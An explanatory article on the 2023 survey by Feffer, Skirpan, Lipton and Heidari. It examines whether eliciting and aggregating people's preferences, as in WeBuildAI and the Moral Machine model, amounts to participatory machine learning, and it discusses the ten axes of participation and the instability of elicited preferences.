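# From Preference Elicitation to Participatory Machine Learning: The 2023 Survey by Feffer, Skirpan, Lipton and Heidari

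## How preference elicitation works and why it was offered as participation

*From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML* is a critical survey of methods that ask people for their preferences and build the answers into machine learning systems. Feffer, Skirpan, Lipton and Heidari, all at Carnegie Mellon University, published it in the proceedings of AIES 2023, a conference on AI, ethics and society (pages 38–48). They concluded that collecting structured preferences does not by itself amount to participation in the design of a system, and they proposed ten axes for judging how far a method lets people without technical training take part.

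Preference elicitation means asking people structured questions, often choices between two options, to infer what they value. Aggregation uses a rule to combine many people's preferences into one decision or model. Researchers who use both often describe the result as participatory machine learning, which means machine learning designed with input from stakeholders, the people who use a system, run it or are affected by it.

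The word "participatory" comes from an older tradition. *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022) traces participatory design to Scandinavia in the 1970s, where workers helped design the technology they would use on the job. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) dates its start to the 1960s and describes its central commitment as researchers and users sharing power over what gets built. *WeBuildAI* presents its own elicitation system as a continuation of that tradition, though answering a questionnaire sounds like much less than sharing power. The case for calling it participation depends on how the system uses people's answers.

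### From answers to a decision rule

Suppose a charity must decide which of two food pantries gets a carload of bread. The designers describe each option with numbers called features, such as the driving time in minutes and the neighbourhood's poverty rate. They then show a person many pairs of options and record which one in each pair the person prefers. They ask for comparisons because people are often inaccurate when they state preferences in absolute terms, as Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo note in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020).

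Next the designers fit a utility function, a formula that scores every option for that one person, usually as a weighted sum of the features. Suppose someone's weights are −0.1 for each minute of driving and +0.1 for each percentage point of poverty. A pantry 10 minutes away, in a neighbourhood with 20% poverty, scores −1 + 2 = 1. A pantry 30 minutes away, with 50% poverty, scores −3 + 5 = 2, so it ranks higher. For this person, one extra minute of driving cancels out one extra percentage point of poverty.

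Nobody answers such questions with perfect consistency, so the model predicts probabilities. In the logistic version, with u standing for utility, the chance that a person picks option x over option y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

Equal utilities give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, so the person in the example should pick the distant pantry nearly three times in four. A gap of 2 gives 88%. The formula follows from assuming that a person's sense of each option's worth varies around a typical value, with random noise that has a Gumbel distribution. WeBuildAI and the Moral Machine voting model, the two systems discussed most below, assume bell-curve noise instead. The reasoning is the same, but the percentages change somewhat. For example, a gap of 1 gives 84% on the scale the Moral Machine researchers used.

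Fitting then means finding the weights that make the person's recorded choices most probable. With a weighted sum and bell-curve noise, the search can't get stuck on weights that are better only than those nearby, so it takes little enough computation to repeat for a very large number of people.

That leaves aggregation. One common rule is the Borda count. With three options, each person's top choice gets 2 points, the middle one 1 and the last one 0, and the option with the most points wins. (With m options, the one in position k gets m − k points.) Here are three people ranking options A, B and C:

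| Ranking | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B > C > A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C > B > A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **2** | **4** | **3** |

B wins. Counting only first choices would have produced a three-way tie, since each option is one person's favourite. The Borda count breaks the tie in favour of the option that nobody put last. A different way to aggregate preferences is to average everyone's weights and apply the averaged formula to all cases, without a vote.

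### One charity's donation rule

Lee and colleagues carried out the whole procedure with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit. Grocers and other donors call the organisation when food is about to expire, a dispatcher picks a recipient such as a pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food over. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place, and often sent them wherever was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

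The charity wanted software that would lighten the work and spread the food more evenly, but engineering can't settle how to balance equity and efficiency. Equity, as the researchers used the word, meant sending food where need is greatest, which can require longer drives. Efficiency meant sending it to the nearest taker, which tends to favour richer areas because that is often where the donors are.

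The researchers consulted 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. Three were the charity's staff, eight came from recipient organisations, six were volunteer drivers and six worked for donors. Apart from the staff, they had replied to an email from the charity, and all but one were white. The people who eat the food were not included, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers judged that these people knew too little about how the service runs. Employees of the pantries and shelters spoke for them instead.

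Building the individual models took several sessions. The researchers chose eight factors that stakeholders had often mentioned in earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed, including travel time, poverty rate, household income, access to fresh food and the number of weeks since a recipient's last donation. Each participant then spent an hour choosing one recipient from each of 40 to 50 randomly generated pairs while thinking aloud. In a later session, participants who wanted to go further wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points to each factor. Thirteen people then judged another 50 to 100 pairs to update their fitted models.

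Fifteen people got as far as choosing between a model fitted to their comparisons and a rule they had written themselves. The researchers showed each person both models without revealing which was which, and went through the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the person's own answers. Ten people chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule. For the 14 people with complete data, the figures in *WeBuildAI* average 83% correct predictions on 50 new pairs for the fitted models and 78% for the handwritten rules. Accuracy varied widely, and one volunteer's fitted model was right only 56% of the time, little better than chance.

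Not everyone chose the more accurate model. A man who ran a shelter and pantry kept his handwritten rule, which was 76% accurate, over a fitted model that was 90% accurate, because he thought a policy should come from principles and distrusted his own case-by-case answers. The two methods also brought out different priorities in one of the charity's staff. Comparing pairs made her think about travel time, as she did at work, while writing a rule made her think about poverty and income. She chose the fitted model because it seemed more realistic to her.

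For each donation, the software uses each participant's model to rank all the eligible recipients, then combines the 23 rankings by the Borda count. All but one of the participants thought that influence should depend on role, and their average split gave the charity's staff 46% of the voting power, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Only three employees shared the staff's 46%, so each of them counted for about five times as much as a participant from a recipient organisation. The software then shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-scoring recipients, with an explanation of how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the final choice.

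The participants thought the process had made the allocation fairer. In interviews, all of them said that the charity's openness and its inclusion of several groups had raised their trust in both the algorithm and the organisation. Eight came to view the charity more sympathetically, some because they had experienced how hard the choices were. One volunteer, however, still called the algorithm fair but trusted the charity less once she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and food access. The researchers who had built the system collected these accounts from a small group of willing people, with no comparison group.

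For the effect on the food itself there are harder numbers. Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made. These are the main results in *WeBuildAI*:

| Measure | Dispatchers | Collectively built algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 = equal shares, 100 = one recipient gets all) | 68 | 42 |
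| Share going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median donations per recipient organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Median poverty rate of the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income of the area served | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance per delivery | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In simulation, the algorithm spread the food more widely than the dispatchers did, sent more of it to poor areas and shortened the drives a little. This is a good result for the algorithm but weaker evidence for participation, because the comparison was with overstretched dispatchers and not with an algorithm that the researchers had written by themselves. Picking recipients at random, which involves no participation, spread the food more evenly than either, with a Gini index of 32. Unlike random choice, which mirrors the mix of recipients on the charity's books, the participants'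 weights favoured needier recipients.

### From 23 voters to 1.3 million

Some of the same researchers had already tried the method with many more people. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 choices made by 1,303,778 people on the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups the car should spare. Each option had 23 features, mostly counts of each type of character at risk (such as pregnant women, female doctors and dogs), plus whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians and whether they were crossing legally.

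The researchers fitted a separate set of weights to each of the 1.3 million people. A car about to crash has no time to process every set of weights, so they averaged them into a single model in advance. In an emergency, the car would use this model to score each available option and take the highest. The researchers also proved that once a single model of this kind stands in for society, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. The option with the highest averaged score would be a winner under the Borda count, a count of first choices, and every other rule that treats the options alike and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking.

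Averaging the individual models lost very little on the researchers' test, which compared the averaged model's pick with the winner of a Borda count over a large sample of rankings drawn from those models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and in 95.1% with ten. But the test checked only the compression of many models into one, not whether the models resembled the people, and each person had supplied only about 14 answers from which to estimate 23 weights. In the researchers' own simulations with ten features, 30 answers per voter were enough to find the group's true winner 84% of the time, and 100 answers raised this to 92%.

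Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged the shortage but expected much of the noise to cancel out across so many voters. They pointed to later work that improved predictions by assuming that people's weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers also help to estimate other people's models. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses the same data and calls the practice of feeding predicted preferences into a voting rule "virtual democracy". But it describes individual models built on 13 comparisons as having low accuracy, and its experiments use one model per country as the voters.

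### Asking people what counts as fair

Pairwise questions can also aim at the yardstick by which engineers judge a system. There are many statistical measures of fairness between groups, common ones often contradict each other, and experts disagree about which to use. Hiranandani and colleagues proposed to infer the measure from people's judgements. They present two classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "grant the loan" and "refuse it", and ask which of the two is better all things considered. Behind the answers they assume a cost of this form:

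cost = (1 − λ) × (weighted errors) + λ × (weighted gaps in error rates between groups)

The number λ represents how much fairness matters relative to accuracy, from 0, where only errors count, to 1, where only the gaps count. The procedure estimates the weights on the different kinds of error, then the weights on the gaps, then λ.

A made-up example shows how one answer narrows the possible values of λ. Two groups of creditworthy applicants are equal in size. Program X wrongly refuses 10% of each group. Program Y wrongly refuses 5% of one group and 11% of the other, so it makes fewer mistakes overall (8%) but leaves a gap of 6 points. With all weights set to 1, X has a penalty of 10(1 − λ) and Y has a penalty of 8(1 − λ) + 6λ, so X is better only if λ is above 0.25. Anyone who picks X therefore has a λ between 0.25 and 1, and a well-chosen second pair narrows the range further. Hiranandani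 and colleagues show that the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of unknown weights, and that the method tolerates some noise in the answers.

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) group this work with that of Ilvento (2020), who also set out to learn a fairness metric, and Jung and colleagues (2021), who also had stakeholders choose among alternatives. They note that Ilvento and Hiranandani's team assume a single respondent, or a group that can reach consensus, so neither needs a rule for aggregating responses.

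Whether this counts as participation depends heavily on who the respondent is. Hiranandani and colleagues allow for one expert, a panel of experts or an entire population of users. They suggest that an internet service could deploy two classifiers and treat the one that draws more engagement as the one people prefer. Users could then be helping to determine what counts as fair without knowing they had been consulted.

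### The proponents' case

Lee and colleagues cited software for scheduling school start times in Boston, which was meant to reduce racial disparities. The community pushed back and the city never adopted it, because the policymakers and developers had overlooked values and constraints that mattered to the people affected. The obvious remedy is to consult people first, which researchers had been doing through interviews and workshops. But a developer then had to interpret what people had said and turn it into code, and in Lee and colleagues' view this step could introduce errors and biases.

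Elicitation removes much of that translation. A person's answers produce the weights that determine the decisions. None of the participants at 412 Food Rescue had a programming background, yet each got a working model that voted on real donation records. This is why Lee and colleagues spoke of "direct participation". They contrasted it with mediated participation, in which designers decide what to do with stakeholders' input. They expected direct participation to bring the usual benefits of political participation: more legitimacy, more trust and better use of what people know about their own needs.

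They also argued that the method makes hidden trade-offs explicit. People who agree that food should go where it is needed may still disagree about how many extra miles that is worth, and an algorithm needs a number. Without elicitation, somebody still picks that number, usually a programmer. At the charity, the exercise showed employees that they had been following different rules, some favouring mid-sized organisations and others large ones. Staff had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied a great deal, and one employee began to wonder whether she had been hearing only from the drivers who complained.

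Preference elicitation also scales. A committee cannot meet over every food donation, but a fitted model can rank recipients for each one in seconds, and a website can put the same questions to a million people almost as easily as to a thousand. However, the two main examples each had only part of this advantage. The Moral Machine reached 1.3 million people and got about 14 clicks from each. WeBuildAI gave its 23 participants time to reconsider, correct their models and argue about voting weights, which took up to five sessions each over a year.

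The last argument is that people can prove theorems about a formula, which they cannot do with a workshop. Under the Borda count, moving an option up someone's ranking can never hurt it, and if two separate electorates choose the same option, so does the combined electorate. Lee and colleagues granted that numbers miss nuances, but replied that an algorithm needs numbers to run, so the choice is about where they come from. Proofs are just as useful to critics. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton analyzed the averaging step in the Moral Machine model and showed that, even when everyone answers honestly, a minority wins less than its proportionate share of the disputed cases.

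## The survey's ten axes and its guidelines

Feffer and colleagues reviewed the literature and compared several existing methods, looking critically at what they called the leap from structured preference elicitation to participatory design. Elicitation turns people's answers into a working decision rule. Its proponents call this participation, but Feffer and colleagues questioned that name. Researchers use both approaches to pursue value alignment, which means getting a system to act on the values people hold, but the approaches differ greatly in how much they let people decide.

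Participatory design began in Scandinavian workplaces, where workers helped decide what the technology would do. Pairwise comparisons come after designers have decided most of that. When 412 Food Rescue's volunteers chose between two pantries, it was already settled that software would rank the recipients and that eight factors would describe them. The volunteers' answers could change the weights in the formula, but picking a pantry gave a driver no way to suggest that the charity recruit more drivers or press grocers to call earlier in the day.

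Other researchers have attributed the problem to the same cause. Robertson and Salehi, in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), called for community deliberation instead of sole reliance on ranked lists. In August 2026, *Participatory Moral AI Is Not Neutral* identified three choices that developers make before anyone votes on a moral dilemma: which features to put to a vote, which voters to include and how to frame the questions.

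Feffer and colleagues advise researchers to evaluate participation along their ten axes. This can show that a method does well on one axis and badly on another, which calling it "participatory" would hide.

### The ten axes

Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues list the ten axes in *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) and apply each one to public opinion surveys about AI. They give examples instead of formal definitions, so the questions in the table paraphrase how they use each axis. The low end comes mainly from their criticism of opinion surveys. The high end is mostly the reverse of the failings they describe, so it is an interpretation, not a standard set by Feffer's team.

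| Axis | Question | Low participation | High participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Who takes part, and for whom do they speak? | A convenient sample passes for "the public" | The affected groups take part, including those who are hard to reach |
| Stage | When do people have a say? | Once, before design begins | From the choice of problem to the running system |
| Setting | Where do people take part, and on what terms? | A standard online form with unclear or uneven pay | A place, language and rate of pay that suit the people |
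| Resources | What money, time and tools support the work? | Enough to collect answers | Enough to bring the results back to people as well |
| Communication | Which way does information flow? | From participants to researchers | Both ways |
| Elicitation | How do researchers draw out people's views? | One short questionnaire | Several methods, over time |
| Conflict resolution | What happens when people disagree? | A statistic absorbs the disagreement | People discuss it and help interpret the result |
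| Feedback | Can people respond to what researchers made of their input? | A comment box at the end | People see the draft and can change it |
| Empowerment | What do people gain, and what can they change? | A fee, and no say over the outcome | A benefit they can name, and power over the outcome |
| Evaluation | Can others check the process? | No published materials | Open methods and, where privacy allows, open data |

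WeBuildAI, the donation system at 412 Food Rescue, would score very unevenly. The scores here are inferred from Lee and colleagues' description of the project, not assigned by Feffer's team.

Elicitation is its strongest point, since it combined comparisons with handwritten rules and brought people back for further sessions. Feedback is also strong, because people could inspect their fitted models and reject them. Few elicitation projects let people object that a model misrepresents them. Noothigattu and colleagues, for example, averaged the Moral Machine models without asking any of the website's visitors whether the models represented them accurately.

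WeBuildAI does worst on representation, because the people who eat the food took no part. How serious this is depends on who ought to be included, and practitioners disagree about that. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, some give priority to the general public and others to a system's users, while the commentary itself argues for starting with the people most affected. WeBuildAI did well at including users, since dispatchers, drivers, donors and recipient organisations all had a vote, but it falls short by the commentary's standard because the people who eat the food have the most at stake.

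The results on the other axes are mixed. On the stage axis, interviews with stakeholders informed the choice of the eight factors, so people had some influence before the first comparison. But the charity already wanted software, and nobody asked the volunteers or the pantries about that decision. On conflict resolution, a Borda count settles each disagreement without discussion, though the participants decided how many votes each group should have. On empowerment, every participant got a model that votes on each donation, but a dispatcher who works for the charity makes the final decision.

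### Opinion surveys on the ten axes

Tahaei and colleagues applied the axes to opinion surveys about AI, a much more limited form of involvement. Governments cite these surveys in their strategy documents, and AI companies use them to shape products. The researchers reviewed 44 papers reporting such surveys, most of them from 2022 and 2023. They also ran a pilot survey with 282 people in six countries on six continents, and subjected it to the same criticism. They chose the ten axes over rival frameworks because the axes were more detailed and included empowerment, reciprocity and reflexivity, the three dimensions of an earlier scheme by Birhane and colleagues.

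The papers did poorly on representation. Fourteen of the 44 claimed a representative sample, but they used the word "representative" inconsistently. Tahaei and colleagues admit that they could have advertised their pilot as spanning six continents, although it had about 50 people per country, all recruited through one website and screened for fluency in English. Even professional sampling can misrepresent a minority. In Britain, one set of survey results put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and another at 6%, with no such gap for the white majority.

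Most of the papers gave respondents no influence over the questions either. Thirty-eight of the 44 reported no testing of their materials before collecting data. In their pilot, Tahaei and colleagues asked a few people who had lived in various countries to walk through the draft, and learned that "stories" could suggest rumours or gossip to a Japanese reader. They might have missed this problem if they had relied on completed questionnaires, even a large number of them.

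Researchers usually have no further contact with respondents after collecting their answers. Only one paper reported repeated rounds of the same survey, and one other compared answers before and after an election. Respondents normally have no way to see or dispute the results, and researchers can use or ignore the answers as they like. The pilot's consent form gave an email address for questions, but nobody wrote to it. The reason is unclear. People may have had nothing to add, or they may have had no reason to follow up on a 22-minute task that paid $5. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, found a similar one-way pattern in ChatGPT's feedback buttons, which encourage quick individual ratings and discourage discussion among users.

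Opinion surveys unsurprisingly do badly on a framework for participation, since many of their designers only wanted to know what people think. Tahaei and colleagues consider surveys effective for narrow jobs such as testing a new feature in an app, but object to using them in place of public engagement on questions that could affect whole populations. The axes are useful here because they separate the surveys' failings by how hard they are to fix. A researcher can easily send respondents a readable summary or test the questions with local people, but giving respondents a say in what a company does with the answers requires the company's consent.

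### What most projects do

How typical is WeBuildAI? Delgado and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 participatory AI projects using a simpler framework. It has four dimensions: why participation is needed, what is on the table, who is involved and what form the involvement takes. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) sets out the four modes into which the answers fall:

- **Consultation:** designers ask people for input, for example by eliciting users' preferences.
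- **Inclusion:** people deliberate about specific design choices.
- **Collaboration:** people help to create the possible designs.
- **Ownership:** people shape the whole design process.

Preference elicitation is the standard example of the lowest mode. Of the 80 projects, 68 elicited people's preferences or values, and 57 of those engaged people only once. WeBuildAI held repeat sessions, so it engaged people much more than was typical. Delgado's team concluded that most projects consult stakeholders about particular settings of a system but don't give them power over the key design decisions.

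The four modes make it easy to sort and count 80 projects, and they are clearly ordered by how much power participants have. But each mode combines features that can vary independently. WeBuildAI falls somewhere between consultation and inclusion, because its participants settled the voting weights as well as answering questions. That placement doesn't show that the people who eat the food were not among the participants. The ten axes show this immediately, but they are much harder to tally.

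Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the researchers behind these projects. *The Participatory Turn in AI*, a summary by two members of the team from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's site, describes practitioners who wanted to give people real power but had limited money and short timelines. Many turned to human or algorithmic proxies. WeBuildAI used both, with pantry staff speaking for the people they feed and a fitted model standing in for each participant whenever a donation arrives.

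Later work gives little sign that these constraints have eased. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) investigated how researchers recruit participants, and described finding, reaching and engaging all the relevant groups as "still a practical challenge". Researchers face this obstacle before they choose a method. For example, 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for the people who ate its food, so a better questionnaire would not have helped to reach them.

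*Participatory AI* (2025), which argues for a return to the Scandinavian approach, reviews several cases that went well beyond a questionnaire and finds gaps in them. One farming project had a farmer on its advisory board and gathered feedback repeatedly through workshops. But farmers didn't own their data, and larger farms that already had the equipment to collect it benefited more. Another project ran field studies and workshops about the future of the work, but it had trouble getting access to workers, did no long-term evaluation and had limited democratic scope. A study of designers included 30 interviews and prototype tests but didn't lead to any design changes. These projects would do well on elicitation and communication, but considerably worse on empowerment and evaluation.

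The recent cases show that richer methods are in use, and that using them doesn't by itself transfer power. But a handful of cases can't show whether one-off consultation has become rarer since 2023. That would take a new count on the scale of Delgado's.

### Is a little participation better than none?

Some of the researchers Delgado's team interviewed replied that limited participation is better than none. This is persuasive as a claim about decisions. Without WeBuildAI's 23 participants, a programmer who knew less about food donation would probably have set the weights. Refusing their help because the process fell short of shared ownership would have made the algorithm worse without giving anyone more power.

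The counter-charge is "participation-washing", which means using token consultation to make a project look legitimate. Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and they warn that participation can be used to extract labour or approval from people. Data & Society's *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* relays the related concern that participants may receive symbolic rather than actual power. Birhane and colleagues, in *Power to the People?* (2022), recall a French slogan that conjugates the verb "to participate" and ends with "they profit". They also observe that methods called participatory differ widely in how much influence they give people over the finished system.

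On this view, a little participation can be worse than none, but only if someone mistakes it for more than it was. A company that has polled its users can point to the poll when critics object. Regulators may become less vigilant, and the people affected may find it harder to demand a real say because they appear to have had one already.

WeBuildAI's results fit both a supporter's view that the participants who warmed to the charity had come to understand it and a critic's view that the charity gained goodwill while keeping the final decision. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing the staff's weights, and a process meant only to improve the charity's image is unlikely to have shown them to her. Her reaction suggests a practical test for washing, namely whether participants learn enough to become more critical of the organisation that invited them.

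The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because limited participation can improve a decision and still mislead the public about who made it. Developers can avoid misleading the public by describing the participation accurately, and helping them do so may be the best use of the ten axes. For example, a developer could accurately report that 1,000 people answered one questionnaire, saw no results and had no power over the outcome, rather than announce a "participatory" system, which would claim much more.

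### Should a project aim high on every axis?

Much of the literature treats participation as a ladder, usually citing Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation. Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs, and Tahaei and colleagues note that attitude surveys sit on the fourth, "consultation". Delgado's four modes are also ordered from less to more participation, and *Participation in the age of foundation models* places them in a long tradition that encourages giving more decision-making power to the people most affected. If the ten axes work the same way, the ideal project scores high on all of them.

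Some of the axes don't rank participation from low to high, though. No setting is clearly best, because a village hall suits some people and an online form suits others. Involving people early doesn't guarantee them influence either. Tahaei and colleagues found that opinion surveys about AI mostly come early, before designers have decided much, and those surveys still gave respondents almost no control.

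Other axes trade off because time with participants is limited. With the same total hours, a project can hear briefly from hundreds of people or at length from a couple of dozen. The 282 people in the six-country pilot spent an average of 22 minutes each, or about 103 hours in total. Divided among 23 people, the number in WeBuildAI, that would be about four and a half hours each, enough for someone to make comparisons, look at the resulting model and object to it. Evaluation also conflicts with privacy. Open data lets outsiders check the work, but Tahaei and colleagues warn that it can expose participants or allow others to exploit what a community has shared.

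Adding up the ten axes into a total would be a mistake, because good pay, a friendly setting and excellent communication could outweigh participants' lack of any influence on the outcome. Critics call such projects participation washing. It makes more sense to read the axes as a profile and ask whether it fits the stakes. A poor result on empowerment matters far more when a system will decide who gets food than in a test of an app's new button.

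Even on empowerment, the top of the scale needn't mean equal power for everyone. WeBuildAI's participants themselves gave the charity's staff the largest share of the votes. An outsider who saw only the final weights would probably conclude that the charity had rigged the vote in its own favour.

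## Whether elicited preferences represent people and can be combined fairly

A project could do well on all ten axes and still build a bad model of what its participants want. Elicitation relies on the assumptions that people's answers reflect stable weights, that comparisons reveal whatever people care about, and that a formula can combine many people's weights without excluding some of them. Researchers have tested these assumptions since the Moral Machine model appeared, with mixed results.

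### Do people give the same answer twice?

Most elicitation projects survey each person once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) instead asked people the same moral questions repeatedly. Participants saw pairs of fictional kidney patients and chose which one should get the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

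When nearly everyone favoured the same patient, individuals gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On controversial pairs they departed from it more often, at an overall rate that Boerstler and colleagues put at about 10–18%. In one such pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and expected working hours. The group split 53 to 47, and individuals departed from their usual answer 14% of the time.

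The measure counts departures from whichever answer came up more often, so someone flipping a coin would score about 41% over 20 presentations, and 14% is far from random. But if a project surveys people only once and each answer is independent, a second survey of the same person would give a different answer on that pair about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

Carelessness explains little of this. On the pair above, people took 13.7 seconds on average over answers that broke with their usual choice and 9.1 seconds over the rest. They wavered more when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the logistic formula predicts. Under that formula, a person facing a utility gap of 1.8 picks the preferred option 86% of the time. Wavering on close calls is therefore compatible with stable weights. Close calls are also the most informative about where a person's preference switches,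 so designers can't just drop them. Boerstler and colleagues consider a single survey adequate where people's preferences are likely to be clear or 80–90% stability is good enough, but not for allocating kidneys.

It is harder to tell whether the weights themselves change. In the second study, models fitted to two different sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. This gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with each other, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so were less noisy. Even an artificial participant who followed one fixed rule perfectly scored 89%, because 60 answers are too few to determine a rule exactly. People's own inconsistency therefore accounts for about nine of the 20 points of disagreement between sessions.

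In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Answers changed 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers sorted people by whether their answers were stable and whether their models were consistent from session to session. They classed 147 people as stable on both measures and 153 as unstable on both, but they split the group at the median, so about half had to count as unstable on each measure.

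The stable people relied more and more on the feature they considered most important. They may have been tired and taking a shortcut, or they may have been working out what they thought. A designer should ignore the first kind of change and respect the second, but both produce the same answers. People who were unstable on both measures kept changing how much each feature mattered to them. Models trained on their individual answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than models of the stable people, and for three of the four sessions used for training, the errors grew over time.

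Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why someone's choices changed, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons too. WeBuildAI's participants gave some of their reasons by thinking aloud, but the Moral Machine model used only people's clicks.

### What a choice between two options leaves out

A stable answer may still leave out what matters most to the person giving it. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* argues this using the example of San Francisco's public schools. Families rank schools, and an algorithm assigns places to satisfy the rankings as far as capacity allows. The district introduced the system in 2011, hoping for diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools, and voted in 2018 to redesign it. The system treats reported preferences much as elicitation projects do, although it doesn't use machine learning.

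Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and found that their school rankings, though recorded as preferences, reflected circumstances as well as values. Comparing the 72 elementary schools took school tours and a lot of searching online. Parents without a car or time to commute couldn't realistically pick a distant school. White, well-off parents said their peers strongly preferred a few schools they saw as the best.

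Some families wanted changes that they could not express by ranking existing schools. The African American Parent Advisory Council asked for high-quality programmes in low-resource neighbourhoods, with protected access for local students. Robertson and Salehi also point out that the schools would remain heavily segregated even if every child got their first choice. A better matching algorithm would therefore not have met the district's goals.

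This is one district, with unusually large stakes and inequalities. Robertson and Salehi accept that preferences can build trust where participants have fairly equal power, and cite WeBuildAI as an example. Some of their remedies are also forms of elicitation, such as letting families weight factors like distance and language programmes. Their other remedy, public deliberation, takes time, and the worst-served families have the least of it. They therefore want deliberation to be easy to join, with help for barriers such as transport and childcare.

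Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, identify a problem that would remain even if participants had equal power and many options to choose from. They use "internal pluralism" to mean that one person judges a decision rule by several priorities, which can conflict. Some of these priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions, so answers to a question about a single case can fail to reveal them at all.

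Suppose a rule must give each of two loaves to either Ana or Ben, and a respondent wants them to end up equal. She would give the first loaf to Ana if Ben is getting the second, and to Ben if Ana is. The same goes for the second loaf. Her wish for equality favors Ana and Ben equally, so it cancels out of her answers. If Ana is her cousin and she has a slight bias towards family, the comparisons will reveal only that bias. A standard learning method would conclude that she cares only about family and give Ana both loaves. Flanigan and Si prove that more comparisons can't fix this, because her answers would follow the same pattern if she didn't care about equality at all. In a related example, someone who wants a split of 55 to 45 ends up with a rule that gives everything to one side.

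The cancellation depends on the respondent weighing every possible outcome of the other decisions equally. Designers can sometimes avoid it by describing the history in the question. 412 Food Rescue's comparisons included the number of weeks since each recipient's last donation, so participants could favour those that had waited longer. But this only works for patterns the designers anticipated.

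Forced choices also hide indecision. One participant in an earlier set of kidney interviews said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20 interviews they examined from this set, although they used a generous definition that included ordinary hedging and self-correction. Someone who is torn may well choose different patients on different days, so indecision could explain part of the instability in the kidney studies.

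### Richer ways to ask

One reply to these criticisms is to ask better questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes and then predict their judgements on new cases. GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up edge cases for people to judge, depending on the version. The experiment had 388 participants, including comparison groups, and covered three topics: which articles people would want to read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

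The interviews often led to better predictions than a paragraph people wrote about their own preferences, and people found them no more demanding. On the moral question about stealing bread, predictions based on the interviews were clearly better than those made with no information about the person, but their advantage over predictions based on the written paragraph was not statistically significant. The study had only 20–30 people per method and topic and used a model that newer ones have long since surpassed, so the moral result is a weak test of what such interviews could do now.

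An open conversation lets people raise considerations that the designers missed. But Li and colleagues scored the interviews by how well they predicted verdicts on a fixed list of cases, so the experiment couldn't show whether people can use a conversation to object to the list itself. A San Francisco parent could tell a chatbot that she wants a better school nearby, but the district would still have to build that school.

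Flanigan and Si propose a different model of the respondent. Each priority gives a score u to a whole decision rule F, and each has a weight ω:

U(F) = ω₁u₁(F) + ω₂u₂(F) + … + ωₘuₘ(F)

In each comparison, the model tallies the evidence for each option separately. If one tally is much higher, the person can decide. If both are high and close together, the person is in conflict, as when a runaway trolley will hit either their mother or 1,000 strangers. If both are low, the person is indifferent, as when the trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. An ordinary utility gap is close to zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish conflict from indifference.

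In simulations, letting people report indecision made learning much faster. In one mid-range setting, the method got close to the true weights after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, its total error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced choices, on a scale where 2 is the worst possible. In other simulations, undecided respondents had to choose and picked whichever option was most like themselves. The learned rule then lost 2.6% of the available value on average, but 39% in the worst case.

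These simulated respondents reported their indecision honestly, but Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might press "can't decide" to save effort. They also suggest asking people to state their priorities directly, then using comparisons to work out the weights. They have not yet tried this with real people, and in the two-loaf example, finding the weight on equality would still require a different kind of question.

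### How averaging shortchanges a minority

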